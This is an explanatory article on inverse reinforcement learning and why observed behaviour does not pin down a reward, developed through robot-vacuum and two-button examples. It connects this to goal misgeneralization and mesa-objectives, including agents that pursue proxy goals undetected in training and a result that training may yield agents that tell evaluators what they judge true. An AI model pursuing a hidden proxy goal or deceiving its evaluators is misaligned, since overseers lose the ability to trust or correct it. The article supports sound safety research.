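# What inverse reinforcement learning can and cannot tell us about a trained agent's goal

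## Two problems: inferring a reward and training a goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. A developer writes down a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent until its behaviour earns a high reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent behave and infers a reward that would explain the behaviour. Researchers developed inverse methods largely to learn from people, such as drivers choosing routes. Inverse reinforcement learning also matters to AI safety, because a trained agent does not always pursue the reward its developer wrote down, and someone then has to work out what it does pursue.

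### The vocabulary, in a three-room flat

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a flat with three rooms in a row: a study, a hall and a kitchen. The *state* is the room the robot is in. At each step it takes one of two *actions*, heading towards the study or towards the kitchen. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. A move to the next room succeeds with probability 3/4, and otherwise the robot catches on a rug and stays where it is. If the robot is already in the room it heads towards, it stays there.

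The *reward* is a number the robot receives at each step. Crumbs fall in the kitchen, so the developer sets the reward to 1 for every step that starts there and 0 for every other step. In general, a reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward one step away counts for 0.8 of its value and a reward two steps away for 0.64. The states, actions, dynamics and discount factor make up the *environment*, which does not include the reward. An environment with a reward is called a Markov decision process.

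A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Its *value function* gives, for each starting state, the average discounted reward that the policy earns from there on. Consider the policy "always head for the kitchen". Starting in the kitchen, it earns 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. The hall gives no immediate reward. From there, the agent reaches the kitchen with probability 0.75 and stays in the hall with probability 0.25, so V(hall) = 0.8 × (0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × V(hall)), which gives V(hall) = 3.75. The same calculation for the study gives about 2.81.

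An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats from any state, and in this flat "always head for the kitchen" is the only one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general condition, known as Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here R is the reward, γ the discount factor, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. The best achievable value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, using the action that makes this total largest. Anyone who knows the environment and the reward can solve the equation to find the optimal policy. Reinforcement learning approximates the solution by trial and error.

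### From behaviour back to reward

A visitor to the flat sees the rooms, the rug and a robot that always heads for the kitchen, but not the developer's reward. Stuart Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inferring the reward from such observations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing one of them. Two of the algorithms need the complete policy, while the third needs only a finite record of the agent's behavior.

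Economists independently arrived at much the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, which also infers preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields have converged on similar mathematics. They also explain why researchers would infer a reward when copying the behaviour is easier. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so past behaviour alone gives a poor idea of what drivers would do under a lower tax. Economists therefore estimated car owners' preferences and computed what people with those preferences would do at other tax rates. Engineers have done something similar on a far larger scale, using 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

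Inferring a reward from behaviour is an ill-posed problem because many rewards fit the same behaviour, and better data does not fix this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell's original paper with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. For example, if the robot earned 0 in every room, every policy would be equally good, including the one the visitor observed. A constant reward therefore fits any behaviour in any environment, so observation can never rule it out. Ng and Russell called this surplus of solutions "degeneracy" and suggested preferring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible way for an algorithm to choose an answer, but it is a convention, and the behaviour gives no evidence that the agent's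 reward is the one with the widest margin.

Ruling out constant rewards still leaves the visitor with more than one possible answer. Suppose the robot's reward were 1 in the kitchen, 0 in the hall and ½ in the study. Staying in the study for ever would be worth 2.5, but setting off for the kitchen would be worth about 3.44, so the robot would leave the study exactly as before and the visitor would see no difference.

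Temperature scales help show how much of this ambiguity matters. The same temperature is 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, because the zero point and the size of a degree are conventions. The readings identify temperature *up to* a choice of zero and unit. Changing the scale doesn't affect whether "it is warmer than yesterday" or "it warmed twice as much before noon as after" is true, but "twice as hot as yesterday" can be true on one scale and false on the other.

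Rewards have conventions of this kind too. Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states therefore give the same incentives as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The result assumes that the process never ends. If the agent could finish early, a bonus for every step would give it a reason to keep going. A change to the reward that leaves something, such as the optimal policy, unchanged is an *invariance*. The set of all rewards that cannot be distinguished using a given kind of evidence is an *equivalence class*. A reward is "identifiable up to" some list of changes if the evidence determines everything else about it.

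The two candidate rewards for the vacuum cleaner differ by more than units. No rescaling or shift turns "kitchen 1, elsewhere 0" into "kitchen 1, study ½, hall 0", since only the second ranks the study above the hall. Amin and Singh call this *experimental unidentifiability*. The observer could distinguish the candidates by watching the agent in an environment where they lead to different behavior, but has not yet done so. They call the ambiguity of units *representational unidentifiability*, and they include the constant reward under this term because no experiment can rule it out.

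### From a known reward to an unknown objective

Unlike the visitor, the robot's developer knows the *training reward*, because she wrote it. Training uses that reward to select a policy, which in a modern system is encoded in the numerical weights of a neural network. After that, the reward plays no part in the robot's decisions. The developer does not know the *learner's objective*, meaning the reward function (if there is one) that the trained agent pursues. An agent pursuing the training reward and an agent pursuing "kitchen 1, study ½, hall 0" would both have behaved perfectly throughout training in this flat.

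The most widely used terms for this distinction come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The *base objective* is the criterion the training algorithm uses to choose among possible systems. In reinforcement learning, this is the expected total training reward. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion the trained system uses to choose among its own possible outputs. In the paper's example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent trying to reach doors and an agent trying to reach red things would score the same in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the trained agent might go to either a door or a red object.

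A system has a mesa-objective only if it is an optimizer in a strict sense, meaning that it searches internally through options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues say that many trained systems may not do this. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well, although its designer did all the optimizing. Good performance therefore doesn't establish that a system is an optimizer, because that depends on how the system works internally.

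The *behavioural objective* is a reward function under which an agent's observed behaviour looks purposeful, regardless of its internal workings. Hubinger and colleagues define it more precisely as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, and they accept that by this definition even bricks and bottle caps have one. Any behaviour is optimal under a reward of 1 for doing whatever the object does and 0 for anything else, so an observer learns nothing from finding such a reward. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) set a stricter test. They attribute a behavioural objective to a system only if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict its behaviour, which excludes an agent that acts at random. The stricter version is more useful for making claims about real systems, because it requires those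 claims to make predictions that could prove wrong.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later stated the training-side ambiguity formally in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Under their condition, a training situation gives no signal against a proxy goal if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. The visitor's question about the robot is similar but not identical, as the constant reward shows. That reward always fits the behaviour an observer has seen, but it fails the training condition because an agent indifferent between rooms could just as well sit in the study, which training would penalize. The set of rewards that explain a policy overlaps with the set that training cannot discourage, but an argument about one does not automatically hold for the other.

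Better feedback alone does not remove the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies agents trained to answer questions honestly, including questions whose answers the developers cannot check. The paper proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The same training could instead produce an agent that gives whatever answers its evaluators would judge true.

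### Who connected the two problems

The link is older than its usual citation suggests. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) defined a "reward-result gap" as the difference between the reward used in training and the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the resulting policy. Hubinger and colleagues took their behavioural objective from this definition. Both groups wrote as if perfect inference would return a single reward function, but it returns an equivalence class of them. In the robot's case, the training reward belongs to the class that fits its behaviour in the flat, so the visitor has no grounds to report a gap, even though the robot may be pursuing the reward function that gives ½ in the study.

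Koch and colleagues trained agents that stayed competent in a new setting while pursuing something other than the training reward (one ran past a coin to reach the end of the level), and remarked in one sentence that the problem resembles unidentifiability in inverse reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, their 2022 revision with Lauro Langosco as first author and the version later papers usually cite, calls the two kinds of unidentifiability "analogous". Citing Amin and Singh, Koch and colleagues add that goal misgeneralization can arise from experimental unidentifiability when the situations that separate an agent's behavioural objective from the intended one first appear at test time.

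That is nearly all they wrote on the matter, which gets a mention in the introduction and one six-sentence paragraph in the related work section. They did not show that any theorem about inverse reinforcement learning carries over to trained agents, and their paper did not depend on such a result. The two problems differ in at least one obvious way. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent has a reward and leaves the observer to choose among the candidates. In training, the learning algorithm's inductive biases (its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well) determine which candidate the agent ends up with, if any.

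In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse, a co-author of Hubinger's paper, describes a "kind of duality" between inferring a reward from a policy and producing a policy from a reward, so that reasoning about one often helps with the other. He also writes that the agenda does not help with inner alignment, the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, except possibly by suggesting what kinds of circuits to look for inside a network. These remarks are compatible because a theorem about which rewards share an optimal policy applies to both problems but does not identify which of those rewards the developer's robot acquired.

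She may need to know soon. Suppose the kitchen door begins to stick, so that only one in ten attempts to get through from the hall succeeds. A robot that pursues the training reward will keep pushing at the door, while one that pursues the reward with ½ in the study will turn round and settle there, even though their training records could be identical. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) study a version of this problem by trying to predict, from the sequence of tasks an agent trained on, which objects it will go for in mazes unlike any it has seen. Someone judging a real agent has to ask both what its training record lets them conclude about its goal and what it lets them conclude about its behaviour where the dynamics differ.

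## Working out which rewards fit an agent's behaviour

The reward function that gives ½ in the study is one of infinitely many that fit the vacuum cleaner's behaviour. Anyone who knows the environment and the policy can work out the whole set once they have chosen a *behavioural model*, which is an assumption about how a reward function leads to behaviour. The simplest model is that the agent always acts optimally. Another is that the agent sometimes makes mistakes, but makes them less often when they would lose more reward. This second model leaves a smaller set of reward functions.

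### An optimal agent

Ng and Russell assumed that the reward depends only on the state. Call it f(s). An agent in state s then receives f(s) whatever it does, so its action matters only through what comes next. The action is optimal if no alternative leads, on average, to states of higher value. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from Bellman's equation:

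Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), for every state s and action a

Here π(s) is the action the agent takes in state s, both sums run over the next states s′, and V is the value function of the agent's policy. V depends on the unknown reward, but in a simple way. Because V(s) = f(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × V(s′), each value is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weights depend only on the environment and the policy. Substituting these sums for V leaves linear inequalities in the rewards alone. In matrix notation they are

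(P_π − P_a) (I − γP_π)⁻¹ f ≥ 0, for every action a

where P_π holds the transition probabilities under the agent's policy, P_a holds those under action a, and I is the identity matrix.

The flat has three rooms and therefore three unknown rewards. Heading for the kitchen is optimal in every room exactly when V(kitchen) ≥ V(hall) ≥ V(study). Solving for the values turns this into two conditions:

f(hall) ≤ f(kitchen)

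f(study) ≤ ¼ f(hall) + ¾ f(kitchen)

If the reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, any reward up to ¾ in the study fits the robot's behaviour. At ¾, staying in the study for ever and setting off for the kitchen are both worth 3.75. There is no lower limit, so the visitor cannot tell a robot that is indifferent to the study from one that would give up almost anything to leave it.

A constant reward satisfies every inequality with equality, so it belongs to the set. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, exclude it by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Any action the agent never takes must then be strictly worse than the ones it does take. They concede that this assumption may be demanding. An agent with two equally good actions could settle on one,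 and an observer could not tell that the other was just as good. Without the assumption, though, the candidates do not sort into equivalence classes. The zero reward would share one optimal policy with "kitchen 1, elsewhere 0" and another with "study 1, elsewhere 0", but those two rewards have no optimal policy in common.

### Moving reward around without changing behaviour

A smaller environment with no randomness makes the arithmetic easier. An agent starts in state S, where it can press button a to go to room L or button b to go to room R. In either room, its only action is to leave, which ends the episode. Leaving L gives a reward of 1, every other action gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Pressing a therefore has a value of 0.9 and pressing b has a value of 0, so an optimal agent presses a.

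Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied how to change a reward without changing the best policy. Give each state any number Φ(s), its *potential*, with 0 for the end of the episode, and replace the reward with

f′(s, a, s′) = f(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is a function of the state. The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it enters s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. Discounting reduces that later loss to γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. Only the loss from leaving the starting state remains. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy from a starting state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best policy stays the best.

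Suppose the potentials are 0.9 for S, 1 for L and 0 for R. The new rewards are:

- pressing a: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0
- pressing b: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9
- leaving L: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0
- leaving R: 0 + 0 − 0 = 0

Pressing a is still better by 0.9. But the original reward describes an agent that wants something in room L, while the new one describes an agent that is indifferent to both rooms and dislikes pressing b. These potentials are the optimal values of the states under the original reward. Shaping with those values always gives the best actions an average reward of 0 and every other action a negative average reward, equal in size to what the agent loses by taking it.

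Engineers use shaping to speed up training by adding hints to the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell traced some well-known "bugs" in the practice to hints that did not have this form. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than shaping and positive scaling may lead to suboptimal policies. Within a single known environment, many more changes are harmless, such as the study's extra ½, which is neither shaping nor scaling.

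### An agent that sometimes presses the wrong button

An optimal agent presses a every time, whether leaving L pays 1 or 100. An observer can learn more from an agent that sometimes presses b. A *soft-optimal* policy maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. In each state the bonus is λ times the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. As λ shrinks towards 0, the agent approaches ordinary optimality. Cao and colleagues write the resulting policy as

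π(a | s) = exp( [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / λ )

Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σ exp( Q(s, a) / λ )

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting soft-optimally afterwards. V(s) is the value of the state, including the bonus. With λ = 1, the two-button agent has Q(S, a) = 0.9 and Q(S, b) = 0, so it presses a with probability e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 1), or about 0.711. The log-odds of a over b, log(0.711 / 0.289), equal the difference between the two Q-values, 0.9.

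Economists derive the same probabilities from their standard model, in which the agent always takes the option it likes best, but a private random shock changes how much it likes each option at each decision. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models produce identical behaviour for a suitable choice of shocks.

Cao and colleagues' first theorem runs the calculation backwards, from policy to reward. Take an observed policy that gives every action some probability, and choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward makes the policy soft-optimal and has v as its value function:

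f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) + v(s)

Half of the proof rearranges the formula for the policy. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and solving for f then gives the theorem's formula, with V in place of v. Every reward that fits the policy therefore has this form.

The other half shows that any v will do. Build a reward from some v, and let g(s) be the gap between that reward's true value function and v, divided by λ. Substituting the formula into the equation for V gives

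exp( g(s) ) = Σ π(a | s) × exp( γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × g(s′) )

At the state where g is largest, the right-hand side is an average of terms that are each at most exp(γ × max g). Hence max g ≤ γ × max g, and since γ is less than 1, max g cannot be positive. The same argument at the state where g is smallest shows that min g cannot be negative. The gap g is therefore zero everywhere, so v is the value function.

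With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining n numbers, one per state, are the values v(s), and the policy leaves them free. It determines how the actions in a state compare overall, but not how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from the states that follow.

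The two-button reward has four numbers: f(a) and f(b) for pressing the buttons, and f(L) and f(R) for leaving the rooms. The agent has a choice only in S, so its policy supplies one number and leaves three free. Eliminating v from the theorem's formula gives a single equation:

f(a) + 0.9 f(L) − f(b) − 0.9 f(R) = 0.9

Every reward that satisfies this equation produces a soft-optimal agent that presses a with probability 0.711. Here are five of them, with the value function that generates each:

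| Candidate | f(a) | f(b) | f(L) | f(R) | v(S) | v(L) | v(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values L | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.241 | 1 | 0 |
| Likes pressing a | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.241 | 0 | 0 |
| Dislikes pressing b | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.341 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids R | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.341 | 0 | −1 |
| Log-probabilities only | −0.341 | −1.241 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Values L" and "likes pressing a" are quite different goals, but they fit the behaviour equally well. Watching for longer does not help the observer choose between the five candidates, because they all predict log-odds of exactly 0.9. More episodes only make the observer's estimate of the log-odds more precise, with a standard error of about 0.07 after 1,000 episodes and about 0.002 after a million.

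The ambiguity also arises in problems larger than this example. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the same formula describes the rewards that fit the behaviour when states are continuous. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend results on identifying the reward to general state and action spaces. Economists had essentially the same result earlier, which Kang credits to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

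### How algorithms choose one answer

Most algorithms still report a single reward, so something other than the behaviour has to select it. Economists often use an *anchor action*, whose reward the analyst assumes is known in every state, usually 0. Kang gives the example of a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, in which replacing the engine is the anchor because the analyst specifies its cost in advance. In the two-button environment, if the analyst uses pressing b and leaving each room as anchors, the algorithm returns "likes pressing a".

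Another common choice is to assume, as Ng and Russell did, that the reward depends only on the state. Then f(a) and f(b) must be equal, so the equation requires the reward for leaving L to be exactly 1 more than the reward for leaving R. The assumption rules out the possibility that the agent likes pressing a, whatever the data show. The two conventions therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same behaviour about whether the agent cares which room it ends up in.

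Kang describes the anchor as a normalization and not a restriction, since the model can still represent any preferences over actions in each state. This is reasonable for reproducing the agent's choices in the same environment, but much less so for saying what the agent wants, unless the analyst knows the anchored reward.

Other methods make the choice less openly. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy algorithms in effect assume a constant value function, which treats the agent as if it cared only about immediate reward. For the two-button agent, a value function of 0 everywhere gives the "log-probabilities only" candidate. Belomestny and colleagues choose the fitting reward with the smallest mean square over the states and actions the agent visits. They say that this selects one representative of the set and does not remove the ambiguity. Someone who reads that an algorithm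 has "recovered" an agent's reward should therefore ask which convention selected it.

### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same

Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state. For many kinds of evidence, they then worked out exactly which changes to the reward leave that evidence the same. Potential shaping is one such change, and the others that matter for observed behaviour are as follows.

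*Positive scaling*, which replaces f with c × f for some positive number c, doesn't change how an optimal agent behaves, but it does change how a soft-optimal agent with a fixed λ behaves. Doubling the two-button reward raises the log-odds of pressing a to 1.8 and the probability to 0.858. An observer can infer the reward's scale from behaviour only if she knows λ, because doubling both the reward and λ leaves the probability at 0.711.

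*Successor redistribution* changes how the reward depends on the next state while keeping its average for each state and action:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × f′(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × f(s, a, s′)

In the flat, an attempt to get from the hall to the kitchen succeeds three times out of four. Suppose the robot receives an extra 1 when it gets through and loses 3 when it catches on the rug. The average is ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = 0, so the robot behaves exactly as it would without these changes. They cancel only at these odds, so they may no longer cancel if the dynamics change. Redistribution also allows any reward on an impossible transition, so if pressing a never leads to R, the reward for that transition could be a million without affecting the robot's behaviour.

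Cao and colleagues note that letting the reward depend on the next state adds no generality in a fixed environment, since one can average over the next states. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reply that this dependence reveals important structure that the earlier analyses miss. Both points are correct. In the flat, averaging loses nothing that affects behaviour, but it hides how many different rewards have the same average. With the flat's three states and two actions, a reward that depends on state and action has 6 numbers, and a soft-optimal policy leaves 3 of them free. If the reward also depends on the next state, it has 18 numbers, of which 15 are free.

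An *optimality-preserving* change is any change that keeps the set of best actions the same in every state. In symbols, there must be a function Ψ such that

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ f′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when action a was optimal under the old reward f. Ψ is then the value function under the new reward. This gives a recipe for building every candidate for an optimal agent. Choose any value for each state, pay the best actions just enough to produce those values, and pay every other action less, by any amount. Cao and colleagues' formula for a soft-optimal agent is similar, except that the observed probabilities determine how much less each action must be worth. For an optimal two-button agent, the equation above becomes an inequality, f(a) + 0.9 f(L) > f(b) + 0.9 f(R). Scaling, shaping and redistribution are all special cases of optimality-preserving changes.

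So far we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's policy in every state. In practice she sees sampled trajectories, which record the states the agent visited and the actions it took. A soft-optimal agent eventually tries every action, so its trajectories come to show its policy in every state it can reach. The only added ambiguity is that the rewards on *unreachable transitions* could have any value. If the flat had a sealed room, for example, the robot's trajectories would never show what it would do inside.

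Trajectories from an optimal agent fit more reward functions, because such an agent also avoids places it could reach. The optimal two-button agent never enters R. If R contained further buttons, the observer would never find out which one the agent would press. The rewards in R could then take any values that did not make pressing b worthwhile. Even a large reward in R would be possible if the penalty for pressing b were large enough.

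Skalse and colleagues also cover a third behavioural model, the *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × A(s, a)). Here β is a positive number, and A(s, a) is minus what the agent would lose by taking action a in state s instead of a best action, if it acted optimally from then on. Unlike a soft-optimal agent, a Boltzmann-rational agent doesn't allow for its own future randomness. The two-button agent has no choices after the first, so both models give it the same probabilities when β = 1/λ. In general the two models can produce different policies, but they leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward.

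The table shows whether each change always leaves the evidence the same. Its last row is for an observer who could read the agent's Q-values directly.

| Evidence | Positive scaling | Potential shaping | Successor redistribution | Any optimality-preserving change | Any change on unreachable transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, all best actions used | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
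| Trajectories from that policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Trajectories from either of those policies | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Q-values | No | No | Yes | No | No |

These results hold for unlimited data from an agent that fits the behavioural model exactly. A real observer has limited data and an approximate model, so she will usually know less than the table shows.

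### Which evidence is more ambiguous

Skalse and colleagues compare kinds of evidence by how ambiguous they are. Evidence X is *no more ambiguous than* evidence Y if any two rewards that produce the same X also produce the same Y, so someone who knew X could, in principle, work out Y.

By this definition, Q-values are less ambiguous than a soft-optimal policy, which is less ambiguous than an optimal one. In the two-button environment, Q-values would distinguish "values L" from "likes pressing a", because leaving L is worth 1 to one agent and 0 to the other. The soft-optimal policy is the same for both, but it does distinguish an agent that gets 1 for leaving L from one that gets 2. An optimal policy doesn't distinguish either pair.

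An agent's mistakes make its reward easier to infer, because how often it makes a mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses. An observer can therefore infer the size of the loss from the frequency of the mistake. Skalse and colleagues find the same effect when people judge which of two trajectories is better. Under their model of human error, noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than perfect ones. They warn that this depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise. An observer who assumes the wrong form will infer the wrong sizes for the rewards.

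Y can also be the answer to a question about the agent. The evidence settles the question if the answer is the same for every reward that fits the evidence. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of evidence are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment, so an engineer who only wants a second agent that presses a can use any of the candidates. But the evidence does not settle whether the agent gets more from leaving L than from leaving R, because the answer is yes for "values L" and no for "likes pressing a". Finding two candidates that give different answers is enough to show that the behaviour does not settle a question, and is often much easier than describing the whole set of candidates.

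No analysis that uses only the two-button agent's choices can separate the five candidates, because anything computed from a policy is at least as ambiguous as the policy itself. A second kind of evidence can help if it is ambiguous in a different way. Q-values reveal shaping but not successor redistribution, while the total rewards of whole episodes reveal redistribution but not all shaping, so the two together are less ambiguous than either alone. However, Skalse and colleagues observe that most kinds of evidence from a single environment share much the same ambiguities, and they suggest combining data from several environments instead.

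## Deciding which ambiguities apply to a trained agent

Someone judging a trained agent can use the theorems about inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. A tester can watch the finished agent and ask which rewards fit its behaviour. The agent then takes the place of the human demonstrator, and the theorems apply directly if the tester knows the environment and has chosen a behavioural model that suits the agent. A developer can instead start from the training reward and ask which objectives an agent could have learned while still doing well in training. She can do this without observing the agent, but the theorems answer only part of her question.

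### The observer's set and the passing set

Suppose that every training episode in the flat starts in the study. For any reward f, let Opt(f) be the set of policies that earn the most f from that start. A tester who sees the robot follow a policy π can narrow its reward down to the *observer's set*:

all rewards f for which π belongs to Opt(f)

The developer can narrow the robot's objective down to the *passing set*:

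all objectives f for which every policy in Opt(f) scores within ε of the best possible training score

The tolerance ε allows an agent that falls slightly short to pass, because training stops after a finite time and rarely finds a perfect policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model finite training in this way. When ε = 0, the condition is the same as theirs for a training situation that gives no signal against a proxy goal. The comparison that follows and the later verdicts on individual ambiguities are derived here from published definitions, and none of these authors states them.

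In a looser version of the passing set, only one policy in Opt(f) needs to pass. The stricter version uses the lowest training score among an objective's optimal policies, and the looser version uses the highest. The table shows how much this difference matters in the flat, where the best possible training score is about 2.81.

| Reward in study, hall, kitchen | Fits "always head for the kitchen"? | Lowest training score of an optimal policy | Highest training score of an optimal policy |
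|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (the training reward) | Yes | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| ½, 0, 1 | Yes | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| 0, 1, 1 | Yes | 1.61 | 2.81 |
| 1, 1, 1 (a constant reward) | Yes | 0 | 2.81 |
| 0, 1, ½ | No | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 1, 0, 0 | No | 0 | 0 |

The constant reward again fits the behaviour but fails the stricter test. The reward "0, 1, 1" also fails, because a robot that is indifferent between the hall and the kitchen could shuttle between them and score only 1.61.

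Only one policy earns the top score in this flat, so with ε = 0 the observer's set is the same as the looser passing set. The stricter set is slightly smaller because it excludes ties. Its conditions are the two inequalities found earlier for the flat, with "less than" in place of "less than or equal to".

A robot with a constant reward could still pass if it happened to head for the kitchen whenever it was indifferent. Training could produce such a robot, since it selects for behaviour. But the robot's success would then come from that habit, not from its objective, so a developer who wants to know what the robot is pursuing loses little by using the stricter test. The tester cannot rule out a constant reward by observing more, but she can by assuming, as Skalse and colleagues do, that the agent takes each optimal action some of the time. The set of rewards she cannot rule out in the flat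 then shrinks to those that pass the stricter test.

The passing set can also contain objectives that a tester would rule out. Suppose the developer gives a reward of 1 for leaving either room in the two-button environment. Every policy is then optimal for the training reward, so an agent that values only L and an agent that values only R both pass. A tester who sees the agent press button a every time can rule out that it values only R, but the developer can't do so from the training reward alone.

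This example also shows why the theorems address only part of the developer's question. They describe rewards with exactly the same optimal policies as hers, but an objective passes as long as its optimal policies are *among* the optimal ones for her reward. "Values only L" has fewer optimal policies than a reward that assigns value to both rooms, so it passes even though it isn't equivalent to the training reward, and a developer who listed only equivalent rewards would miss it.

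A tolerance above zero allows more objectives. Suppose the kitchen door sticks in 1 per cent of training episodes, so that only one in ten attempts to get through succeeds, and the robot can tell when the door is sticking. In those episodes, a robot that values the study at ½ stays where it is and earns no training reward, while the best policy earns about 1.07. Averaged over all episodes, the robot loses about 0.011, or 0.4 per cent of the best score. A developer who accepts any score within 1 per cent of the best would pass this robot, even though training included the situation that distinguishes the two goals.

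Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that situations distinguishing the proxy from the true goal make up at most a share ε of training. They prove that some policy then scores within ε of the best possible score in training and pursues the proxy wherever the developer deploys it. They note that this shows only that such a policy exists, and leaves open which policy training will find.

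For a soft-optimal agent, the stricter and looser tests are the same, because each reward has exactly one soft-optimal policy. In the original two-button environment, a constant reward makes such an agent press each button half the time, so both sets exclude the constant reward if the agent favours a at all. The soft-optimal model is not always the right choice, though, because many training algorithms add a bonus for randomness. If training with such a bonus succeeds, the agent presses a with probability 0.711 because that maximizes the *training* reward plus the bonus. The frequencies then reflect a reward that the developer already knows. They measure the agent's own objective only if the agent's randomness comes from weighing its own gains and losses, which the tester would have to show separately.

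Both sets also assume that the agent has a reward-like goal, which some agents may not have, and that this goal depends only on the states and actions in the developer's description. If a robot's goal were to avoid the noise of its own motor, but her description left out noise, neither set would include that goal.

### Which ambiguities could matter

If two possible objectives differ by one of the changes in the table below, an optimal agent behaves the same in the training environment whichever one it pursues, and so gets the same score. The developer therefore can't tell from the agent's training behaviour or score which objective it is pursuing. The important question is whether the difference could affect the agent's behaviour in any other environment.

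The last column instead shows whether making the same change to the developer's *training reward* would alter how far policies fall short of the best. If it would, different objectives might pass.

| Change | Could the difference show in an optimal agent's choices elsewhere? | Would the same change to the training reward alter the shortfalls? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | No | Only by a common factor |
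| Constant shift | Yes, where the agent can affect the length of an episode | No, if all episodes last equally long |
| Potential shaping | No, if the discount factor stays the same | No |
| Successor redistribution | Yes, if the dynamics change | No |
| Change on unreachable transitions | Yes, if the agent can get there | No |
| Other optimality-preserving change | Yes, if the dynamics change | Yes |

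**Scaling** is harmless, because it changes only the unit of the reward.

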